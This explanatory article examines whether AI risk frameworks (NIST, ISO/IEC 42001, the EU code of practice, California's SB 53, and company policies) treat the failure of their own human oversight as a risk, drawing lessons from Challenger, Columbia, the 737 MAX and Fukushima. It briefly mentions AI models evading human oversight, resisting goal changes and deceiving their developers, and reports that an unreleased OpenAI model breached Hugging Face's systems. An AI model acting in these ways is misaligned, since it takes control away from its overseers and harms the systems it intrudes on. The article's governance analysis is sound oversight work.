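# AI risk management frameworks and the failure of their own governance

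## What a risk management framework assumes about the people who run it

An AI risk management framework is a set of procedures an organization uses to find, judge and reduce the risks of its AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a general framework that any organization can adopt, and international standards bodies publish others. The large AI developers also write their own, usually called safety frameworks, for the severe risks of their most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks, or a model that its developer can no longer direct or shut down. Prominent examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Some frameworks now also serve legal purposes. OpenAI wrote a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet California's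 Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice. In it, OpenAI counts as a severe harm a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage or losses.

All of these frameworks depend on people to run the tests, read the results and sometimes tell an executive that a launch must wait. The governance process consists of the people, committees, rules and audits used to decide whether the risk work is adequate and whether a model may proceed. Governance failure occurs when that process approves, misses or cannot stop something that its own rules exist to prevent. The questions are whether a framework should list governance failure as a risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and how an organization would manage it.

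### The risk management cycle

Risk management is much older than AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that found five steps common to most industries: plan, identify, analyse, treat and monitor. In the planning step, the organization decides how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible for what. It then repeats the other four steps in a cycle as its systems change.

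A developer identifies risks by searching the literature and asking experts to probe the model without a fixed list of things to look for. It then writes out, step by step, how each danger could lead to real harm. It analyses the risks by estimating how likely and how severe each harm is and comparing the result with a risk tolerance, a level of risk it has committed not to exceed. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer cannot measure this chance directly, so it pairs a measure of the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking exercises, with a measure of the protection, such as how often users get past the model's refusals. Once the danger measure reaches a certain value, the protection measure must meet a set value too.

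Treatment means putting the safeguards in place. Monitoring means measuring both numbers again, during training and after release, because new tools and further training can make a model more capable than when the developer last tested it.

Campos and colleagues add a strict rule that a developer that cannot reach the required level of protection must pause development until it can. Although the rule is written as an automatic stop, one person in the company has to declare that the score counts as crossing the line, and another has to accept the delay. The five-step list treats such decisions as part of planning. Campos and colleagues instead divide their own framework for AI into four components: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. They argue that governance needs its own component because AI has little regulation and young risk practices, and they summarize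 it as deciding "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done."

### One release, from test to audit

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

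The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* sets out who handles a release of this kind. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The roles in the 2025 version are still a good guide to how such a process works.

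The company first runs a set of automated evaluations and compiles the results into a Capabilities Report. The people who do this work can change while the written policy stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over such a change. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

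The report then goes to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, request more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. Under the policy, it tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

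The chief executive or their designee gives approval. The group advises, but leadership can decide without it, and the policy states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership. According to OpenAI's 2024 statement *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

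Outside checking is the newest layer. The 2025 policy leaves it to OpenAI to judge whether a release warrants third-party tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* went further and named four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the actual terms are narrower. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring the company in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees at all and that none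 can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to further employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Anthropic distributes the roles differently. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report after approval, but they must approve it themselves when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already pose. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, and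 the policy limits that check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

Each step in both companies works only if the people responsible act in a particular way, and a framework that only names their roles assumes that they will. The testers have to report bad news, and the reviewers have to be willing to recommend against a launch that their colleagues have spent months preparing. The executive who receives that advice has to take it seriously. The board has to learn enough in time to overrule the executive, and the auditor has to see the relevant material.

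### Having controls and modelling their failure

An organization can build thorough governance controls into its framework, such as a review committee, a required approval, a reporting channel or an audit, without ever treating the failure of those controls as a risk with its own causes, warning signs and countermeasures. A smoke alarm, for example, is a control. Modelling its failure means asking how the battery might die, how anybody would notice, and who would wake the household in that case.

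Assessments of company frameworks often look at whether oversight roles exist, which is a separate question from whether the company has planned for the people in those roles failing to do their jobs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scoring exercise, gives Microsoft zero for having people who can challenge management on risk decisions and zero for a central risk function, because Microsoft's framework mentions neither. It gives Microsoft half marks for internal audit. The assessors could not tell whether the auditors examine how well risk controls work or only whether staff follow procedure. This comes close to the second question, since it concerns a control that might exist without doing its job. But a company could earn full marks for designating someone to challenge management and still have no plan for what to do if that person fails to speak up.

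The more theoretical work has the same gap. Campos and colleagues justify nearly every control they recommend by describing a failure. Without an independent risk officer, developers are likely to put deadlines ahead of safety. Managers at each level have reasons to pass good news upward, so the people at the top may get only a small part of the information they need. Risk processes without independent checks can become "purely performative". Campos and colleagues describe these governance failures well, but the harm scenarios they ask developers to write start from what a model can do or tends to do, and a scenario in which the risk officer keeps quiet has no obvious place among them.

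One clause in Anthropic's policy guards against a failure of the reporting channel itself. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, among others, and when a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Modelling governance failure means asking how each control could fail, estimating how much that would matter, and deciding what would reveal the failure before it did harm.

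### The main ways oversight goes wrong

*Capture* means that a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks. A home inspector who gets most of his work through one estate agent learns to write gentle reports, because harsh ones spoil sales and the agent stops sending him work. This happens without a bribe, and the inspector may believe every word he writes. To guard against capture, Anthropic's policy is that its outside reviewers should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

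*Checkbox compliance* means that people perform and document the required steps without affecting the risk the steps are meant to reduce. For example, a caretaker might sign the monthly sheet for the smoke alarms without ever pressing the test buttons, and an audit of the sheet would not reveal this.

*Incentive pressure* means that schedule, money or competition pushes decision-makers to discount safety evidence. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, said that rewarding workers for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. For example, a warehouse worker who cuts a hand might wrap it up and say nothing so that the team keeps its bonus. The manager might then skip the safety review because the record is clean.

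*Normalization of deviance* means that people come to accept breaking a safety norm because nothing bad has happened yet. A driver ignores a brake warning light, gets home safely, does the same the next day, and after a month no longer thinks of the light as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI companies and stress that it does not require bad intent. Competent people sincerely believe that they are acting safely, and their organization keeps giving them reasons to believe it. This makes it harder to catch than a deliberate gamble, in which somebody knows that a rule is being broken.

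In reliability engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause disables several safeguards that someone had counted as separate. For example, if a traveller sets two alarm clocks but plugs them into the same socket, a power cut will stop both from ringing.

These categories overlap in practice, but they need different remedies. An auditor with no financial stake in a company provides some protection against capture, but does very little to counter the incentive from a bonus that depends on the launch date.

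### Three signatures

Suppose a company releases a model only after its heads of safety, security and legal affairs have all signed. On paper, the release has three barriers. But all three people report to the executive who set the launch date and decides their budgets and promotions.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three signers, judging freely, would overlook a serious problem one time in ten. If their judgments are independent, all three overlook it one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose that for one launch in twenty, the executive wants to keep the launch date so badly that all three sign regardless of the evidence. The chance that a dangerous model gets all three signatures is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5 percent, roughly fifty times higher than if the signers were always independent. Adding a fourth signer from the same reporting line would barely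 change it. Making one of the three independent of the executive would reduce it a great deal, without adding a signature.

OpenAI's process has a similar feature. Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms that it may renew, and then makes the decisions on which the group advises. The board committee above them also gets its briefings from leadership. None of this is evidence that anyone's judgment has suffered, and the board's power to reverse a decision does distinguish this process from the three signatures. Still, before counting the group, the chief executive and the board as three separate barriers, an analyst would have to show that pressure on leadership could not weaken all of them at once.

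The reason to model governance failure is that every estimate of the risk left after safeguards assumes that governance works, so an organization that never examines how its governance fails is likely to understate its risk. Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift towards disaster, and one that has never looked for such drift is unlikely to notice it in time.

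The case against the analysis is that the organization whose oversight is in doubt would carry it out, and it could become one more form to fill in. Barkett and colleagues themselves doubt that new rules would be enough on their own. They concede that the full evidence for this kind of drift exists only after the failure, so any earlier estimates would be rough. Making them would also take staff time away from testing the models.

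## Checking what a framework says about its own failure

Anyone who writes or judges a framework can learn a good deal about how it would cope with failed oversight just by reading it, before estimating any probabilities. Five questions work for almost any framework:

1. Does it name the failure of oversight as a source of risk?
2. How would anyone notice the failure?
3. Who outside the chain of command would hear of it?
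4. What happens by default when someone skips a step?
5. Who may change the rules, and with what notice?

Suppose a company's rules require its safety committee to review all the test results before a release. On launch day the committee has read only half of them, but an executive releases the model anyway. This is a governance failure, but nothing bad happens that month, so nobody outside the company has any reason to suspect it.

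### Four texts and their legal force

Companies can build on four public texts, two of them general standards and two tied to law. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists outcomes for an organization to reach under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). An online playbook suggests ways to reach them, and users can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization, is also voluntary, but a company can hire an outside body to certify that it complies.

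The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they do. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025. The Commission's power to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, began a year later.

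California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

### Whether failed oversight counts as a risk

The European Commission's code has the longest list of things that can go wrong, with 37 possible sources of severe risk for providers to draw on when they assess a model. Fourteen are capabilities, such as hacking or evading human oversight. Ten are tendencies, such as resisting a change of goals. The other 13 concern the model's setting, including weak infrastructure security and the level of human oversight (for example, how autonomously the model acts). The list does not include an executive releasing a model before the committee has finished.

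The list is open-ended, so a provider could add such an executive. The code defines a source as a factor that might give rise to a severe risk, alone or with others, and a bypassed committee fits that definition. The code also counts hostile operations by senior management as insider threats, which providers must protect their models against. A provider must therefore plan for an executive who steals a model, but has no matching duty to plan for one who releases it too early.

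The code has a similar gap in its rules for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Providers must leave a safety margin in case their tests have missed something or users get around their safeguards. The code's glossary lists three types of safeguard (safety, security and governance), but the clause on the margin mentions only safety and security. It therefore requires providers to allow for the failure of a content filter, but not of a committee.

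SB 53 makes the same distinction. A developer's framework must describe how the company manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. The act does not require the framework to cover the risk that managers get around them. It treats internal governance as a control: the framework must describe the practices that ensure the company carries out its other processes, but the developer need not consider how those practices might fail.

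NIST's *Govern*, the playbook's chapter on governance, describes more of the causes in ordinary language, including incentive pressure and something close to capture. It advises organizations to prevent conflicts of interest and to counteract "confirmation bias and market incentives" that may hinder risk work. It notes that testers who are independent of developers can help guard against groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project after spending heavily on it. It warns that without consistent testing policies, people may bypass or ignore risk management.

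But the advice appears only in the chapter on governance. The risks that an organization measures come from the map function, which mostly concerns the AI system, its uses and its effects on people. One item under measure covers risks "associated with transparency and accountability", and an organization could include a bypassed committee there if it had first mapped that as a risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes nearest to addressing the failure of the governance it requires. Clause 6.1 requires an organization to determine the risks it must address so that its AI management system can achieve the intended results. The committees and reviews are part of that system, so on a plain reading their failure is one of those risks. But the clause uses wording that ISO shares across its management standards and gives no examples of such failures, so a company could probably satisfy an auditor with an entry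 about staff shortages alone.

### How anyone would notice

The ISO standard is strongest here. Clause 9.2 requires the organization to audit itself at planned intervals, using auditors who can be impartial, to check whether it follows its own requirements and whether the system works. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the audit results and trends in breaches. Clause 10.2 requires the organization to find the cause of a breach, look for similar ones, and later check that its remedy worked. An auditor who sampled recent releases would have a fair chance of finding the half-finished review, and the company would then have to explain how it happened.

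The weakness is that the findings go to managers, who may include the executive responsible. The standard also covers only an organization's management processes, not the measured behaviour of the AI system, as Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. An audit can therefore confirm that a committee met and signed without showing that it judged the model correctly.

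Providers that sign the European Commission's code must assess whether they are following their own framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. They must record each breach and the reasons for it. If they find a risk of further breaches, they must write a plan to prevent them. These requirements partly treat governance failure as a risk to be managed, because they cover possible future breaches as well as past ones.

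Providers must make the assessment sooner if they have reason to think that something has undermined their adherence. The code gives three examples: a change in how the provider develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and a change in the risks. The examples do not include the head of safety resigning or an executive overruling the provider's committee, although a careful provider might reassess in those cases anyway.

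The code also has providers promote a healthy risk culture and lists some possible signs of one, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, or people using the internal reporting channels and seeing a response. These are only examples and have no target values, so a provider could sign the code without ever running a survey.

In its framework, NIST asks organisations to review their risk management process periodically, but all seven actions its playbook suggests for that item are about AI systems instead, such as monitoring their performance, responding to incidents and letting users opt out. NIST puts the relevant advice under a neighbouring item, where it suggests naming the people who will judge how well the risk processes work and correct them.

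SB 53 addresses this point the least. It requires a large developer to review its framework once a year, but not to check whether anyone has been following it.

### Who outside the chain of command would hear of it

SB 53 does much better at getting information out. Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the state's Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though a report does not have to go to an officer or director accused in it.

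In the example, a member of the safety committee would have this protection, but an engineer on another team who noticed the early release might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The company itself would probably not have to report an unfinished review. Developers must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the definition covers deaths and injuries, catastrophes, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

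The main criticism of SB 53 is that it obliges companies to follow their frameworks but gives the state no routine way to verify that they do. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but it doesn't require an independent auditor to examine those statements. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The Attorney General therefore has to learn of a breach from an employee, a journalist or an accident. Critics have already accused AI companies of breaches, and such disputes are hard to settle from public documents alone.

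In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues make the same point about published frameworks in general: without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with good practices and sparse documents from one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. The penalties and the protection for employees give companies some reason to comply, but they work best where somebody inside the company is willing to speak up.

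In Europe, the regulator gets more information directly from companies. Providers who follow the European Commission's code give its AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. By the time a model goes on the market, they also send a report explaining how they decided to proceed. A truthful report on the example would reveal the half-finished review. The AI Office can also ask for records of other key decisions. However, the code does not tell providers to send the yearly assessment of adherence, which would be the most useful document.

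The code also forbids providers from retaliating against independent evaluators who act responsibly, and providers normally cannot delay these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators examine the model, so they might show that it is dangerous without learning that the committee had not finished its work.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires no report to the public or a regulator. If a company wants a certificate, the certifying body sees its audit records. NIST suggests protecting whistleblowers and defining ways to escalate concerns outside the organization, but lets each organization decide who receives them.

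### What happens when someone skips a step

A good default puts the burden on the person who wants to go ahead. Under the European Commission's code, for example, a provider may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, including when nobody has made that determination, it must restrict or withhold the model and add safeguards.

But the provider makes that determination itself. The executive in the example could rely on half the evidence and sign a statement that the risks are acceptable. This would break the code, because the provider must consider all the information from its risk analysis, but the release would go ahead and someone would have to discover the problem later.

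The code is stricter about one kind of exception. A provider that cannot finish its report to the AI Office on time may send it up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report first and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. This is a waiver, a formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement, and the provider cannot grant it to itself.

SB 53 by default holds a developer to whatever it has written in its own framework. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time the company violates that framework. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the act counts as large. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can hardly break a promise to review results "as appropriate", unlike a promise to finish every review before release. The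 act therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, at least where no one is pressing them to be specific.

The ISO standard treats the skipped review as a breach to correct, but does not itself stop the release. The NIST framework attaches no consequence to it. Its playbook suggests that organizations write policies for approving, conditionally approving and rejecting AI systems. Those policies would be a natural place for a company to set its own default for skipped reviews.

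### Who may change the rules

An executive who does not want to break a rule can sometimes change it. None of the four texts requires a company to announce such a change in advance.

Providers who follow the European Commission's code must record how and why they changed their framework, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it under their own procedures. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this means a developer could weaken a rule and release a model before publishing either document. ISO/IEC 42001 requires only that the organization plan its changes, and NIST's playbook suggests that policies include requirements for managing change.

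Recent revisions show why companies need to give reasons for changing their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The earlier one named three internal councils with a role in governance, and the later one refers to an "appropriate governance function". xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to external testing of its safeguards, and the August version dropped this. Neither company clearly justified the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or merely lowered its standards. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave up a significant promise to pause development even if its competitors did not, but it published a long explanation that readers could at least argue with.

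| | NIST framework and playbook | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; NIST is revising it | Voluntary; companies can seek certification | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Law, in effect from January 2026 |
| Names failed oversight as a risk? | Playbook names causes, but the list of risks to measure does not | By implication, as a risk to the management system | No, but providers may add it | No; mentions only models that get around oversight |
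| How anyone would notice | Periodic review | Internal audit, management review, corrective action | Self-assessment at least every 12 months | Mainly through staff |
| Who outside would hear | Each organization decides | Certifying body, if there is one | AI Office, through reports and on request | Attorney General, if an employee speaks up |
| Default when someone skips a step | None | Find and correct the cause | No release until the provider judges the risk acceptable | Whatever the company's framework provides; possible fine |
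| Notice of rule changes | None | None outside the organization | To the AI Office, within five business days after approval | To the public, within 30 days after the change |

### What twelve companies have promised

Because the public texts leave so much to the companies, the companies' own documents matter. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They rated each framework on 65 criteria, from zero if it did not mention the matter to 100 percent. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

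The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8. On governance alone, the median was 20 percent and Anthropic again scored highest, with 49. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 75 percent on governance if it copied the best provision any of its peers had written for each criterion. That is 55 points above the median, a wider gap than for any other part of risk management. They suggest that the gap may exist because companies have not adopted established governance practices. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, whereas some methods for measuring the risks of AI may not exist yet.

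The 12 companies had written down who makes release decisions much more fully than who checks them. Ten scored at least 50 percent for setting out how they decide whether to release a model. But seven, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, scored zero on internal audit, which is the most obvious way to notice a skipped review. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

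These figures describe documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. A company could also earn marks for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the skill or independence to find anything. The scoring also involves judgment. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall, and its score may be fair, but readers should know that SaferAI helped to write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

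Several of the documents have also changed since. Anthropic has replaced the May 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, and OpenAI, which came second, was rewriting its framework by August 2026. The scores are better evidence of what companies put in writing in 2025 than of how they rank now.

### Whether frameworks ignore their own failure

AI risk frameworks partly address the failure of their own governance. ISO/IEC 42001 has organizations look for breaches and their causes, the European code makes providers plan against future ones, and NIST's playbook lists several of the pressures that lead to them. But none of the four texts explicitly requires an estimate of how likely the committee is to fail and how much danger its failure would add to a release. They mostly treat governance failure as a compliance matter that a company deals with after it happens.

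Galdon Clavell and colleagues, of the AI auditing firm Eticas, go further than any of them. Their taxonomy, a structured list of risks for use in audits, makes governance a separate category alongside privacy, security and bias. This category covers inadequate accountability, poor documentation and weak compliance processes. They argue that real incidents are mainly failures of governance, as when an AI system discriminates because no process required anyone to test it for fairness before release. They base this on their experience auditing more than 50 systems, but give no count of incidents to support it. They have also demonstrated their full grading method only on privacy and bias, so it is not yet clear how an auditor would use it to grade a governance risk.

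Their own principles suggest treating governance failure as a root cause rather than a harm. They criticize other lists for mixing harms, such as discriminatory decisions, with root causes, such as a lack of diversity in the development team. A weak safety committee injures nobody by itself, but it makes other harms more likely, from cyberattacks to loss of control over a model. A company that lists governance failure as one more item after biological weapons could score it without changing any other estimate. It would do better to record governance failure as a source of risk, as the European code defines the term, and estimate how much it adds to the risk of each listed harm.

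*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos and colleagues, already has most of what this check needs. It gives each risk an owner, puts the board above senior management, and adds auditors who are shielded from peer pressure. It also pairs measures of danger with measures of protection, which cover security against theft, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a capable model will not cause harm. A company could add a measure of oversight, such as the share of releases that the safety committee finished reviewing before anyone approved them. In the example of the early release, that share would have dropped immediately, even though nothing else went wrong that month.

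## How oversight failed in three industries

To choose a measure like this one, a company needs to know how oversight tends to fail. The best evidence comes from industries where investigators have obtained internal records and questioned the people who made the decisions. NASA lost two space shuttles after schedule and budget pressure weakened its safety reviews. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators came to depend on the companies they were supposed to check.

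### Challenger: having to prove that a launch is unsafe

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw the work.

The forecast for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, and on that flight gas had leaked past a seal. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA wait for at least 53°F. George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the line for half an hour. One of them asked Robert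 Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching.

A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that this was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. The engineers had almost no data on cold seals, so once they had to prove danger, the missing data counted in favor of launching.

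NASA had offices for safety, reliability and quality assurance, but nobody thought to invite them to the call. The presidential commission noted that, after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned the safety staff. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who was also Hardy's superior. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20 for the whole agency. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth.

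These offices held the evidence they needed. In the shuttle's first nine flights, inspectors found one case of O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed. More than half the missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, *Challenger*'s last, had such trouble. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who ran the Marshall office, said afterwards that with the figures assembled properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

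Senior managers knew even less. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level of management, but it did not, so Mulloy could waive his own constraint without anyone above Marshall finding out.

An outsider could have seen that the safety offices reported to the people they checked, and that Marshall's safety staff was shrinking while the number of flights grew. The O-ring problem was much harder to see from outside. After the fatal Apollo fire in 1967, Congress had created an independent advisory panel on aerospace safety, which had reviewed the shuttle since 1971. But the commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked at the booster joint.

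### Columbia: a safety office without its own money

The commission recommended a new safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programs it oversaw. NASA soon announced that it had created one, under an associate administrator who reported to the head of the agency. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth and killed another seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing.

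The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's new safety office had never matched the recommendation. Its head did not have direct authority over safety work across the agency, and the safety staff at NASA's centers still got most of their funding from the programs they were checking. In the 1990s, NASA also handed much of the shuttle's daily operation to a single contractor and cut tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points. By 2003, the shuttle program was deciding for itself how much safety oversight it needed.

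Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. During *Columbia*'s last flight, a team of engineers wanted images of the spacecraft to check for damage from a foam strike. Program leaders had decided the strike was harmless before anyone analysed it, and they spent at least as much time checking that the request had followed the rules as asking why anyone wanted a picture. The safety staff did not speak up. Yet in its first briefings to the board investigating the accident, NASA said that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem.

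Here an outsider could have seen a great deal, because several had already written it down:

- In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organization. It suggested central funding, which NASA never introduced.
- In 1996, the advisory panel on aerospace safety reviewed the new contract and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks.
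- In 1999, after several close calls, a review team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify greater risk.
- In 2002, a task force found that no independent safety group had the power to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving one such group a "third key", without which no shuttle could launch.

Three of these four reviews found the weakness that the board later blamed, but none had the power to make NASA fix it. After the accident, NASA created an independent technical authority and had analysts look for ways it too could fail.

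### Regulators that relied on the companies they regulated

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. It wanted regulators to approve the MAX as a version of the existing 737, which would spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and Boeing's assessors judged the change acceptable at each step.

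The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for overseeing Boeing. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorized representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the agency to trust Boeing's work when it should have verified it. Some FAA engineers raised concerns about the certification, but a congressional investigation found that their managers had overruled them.

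Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had already worked well in a military tanker. The version on the MAX differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Outsiders could have known that Boeing's staff did the FAA's work, because the arrangement was legal and public. Congress tightened it in 2020. But only people inside Boeing and the FAA could have known how far MCAS had changed since the first assessment.

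The regulator was even less independent at Fukushima. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, which reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

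The parliamentary commission found that since 2006, both TEPCO and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to prepare, but gave it no specific instructions. A second government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had earlier told plant operators that they need not plan for a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for this. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and this was public information.

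Capture therefore took different forms in the two countries. The FAA lost the ability to judge the aircraft independently because the people who understood it best worked for Boeing. The Japanese agency understood the danger well enough but did not use its authority. Hiring more engineers would have helped the FAA much more than it would have helped the Japanese agency.

The four accidents give a first list of failures that someone running an AI safety framework can look for:

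| How oversight failed | Accident | What to ask an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| People who urged delay had to prove danger | *Challenger* | If test results are inconclusive on launch day, does the model wait? |
| Safety staff missed the decisive meeting | *Challenger* | Can a release meeting go ahead without them? |
| One manager imposed a restriction and waived it | *Challenger* | Who else must approve or hear of each waiver? |
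| Programs paid for their own safety checks | *Columbia* | Who sets the safety team's budget and its share of computing power? |
| Leaders reached a conclusion before the analysis | *Columbia* | Had executives promised a launch date before they saw the results? |
| Company staff did the regulator's work | 737 MAX | Which of an outside assessor's findings rest on tests that the company ran? |
| Managers overruled technical staff | 737 MAX | Does anyone outside that chain of command see the objection? |
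| The regulator knew of a danger and gave no order | Fukushima | When an outside body finds a problem, who must act, and by when? |

### Rival theories of why accidents happen

If an AI company responded to a near miss by adding a second review committee, accident researchers would disagree about whether this made the company safer and how to model the change.

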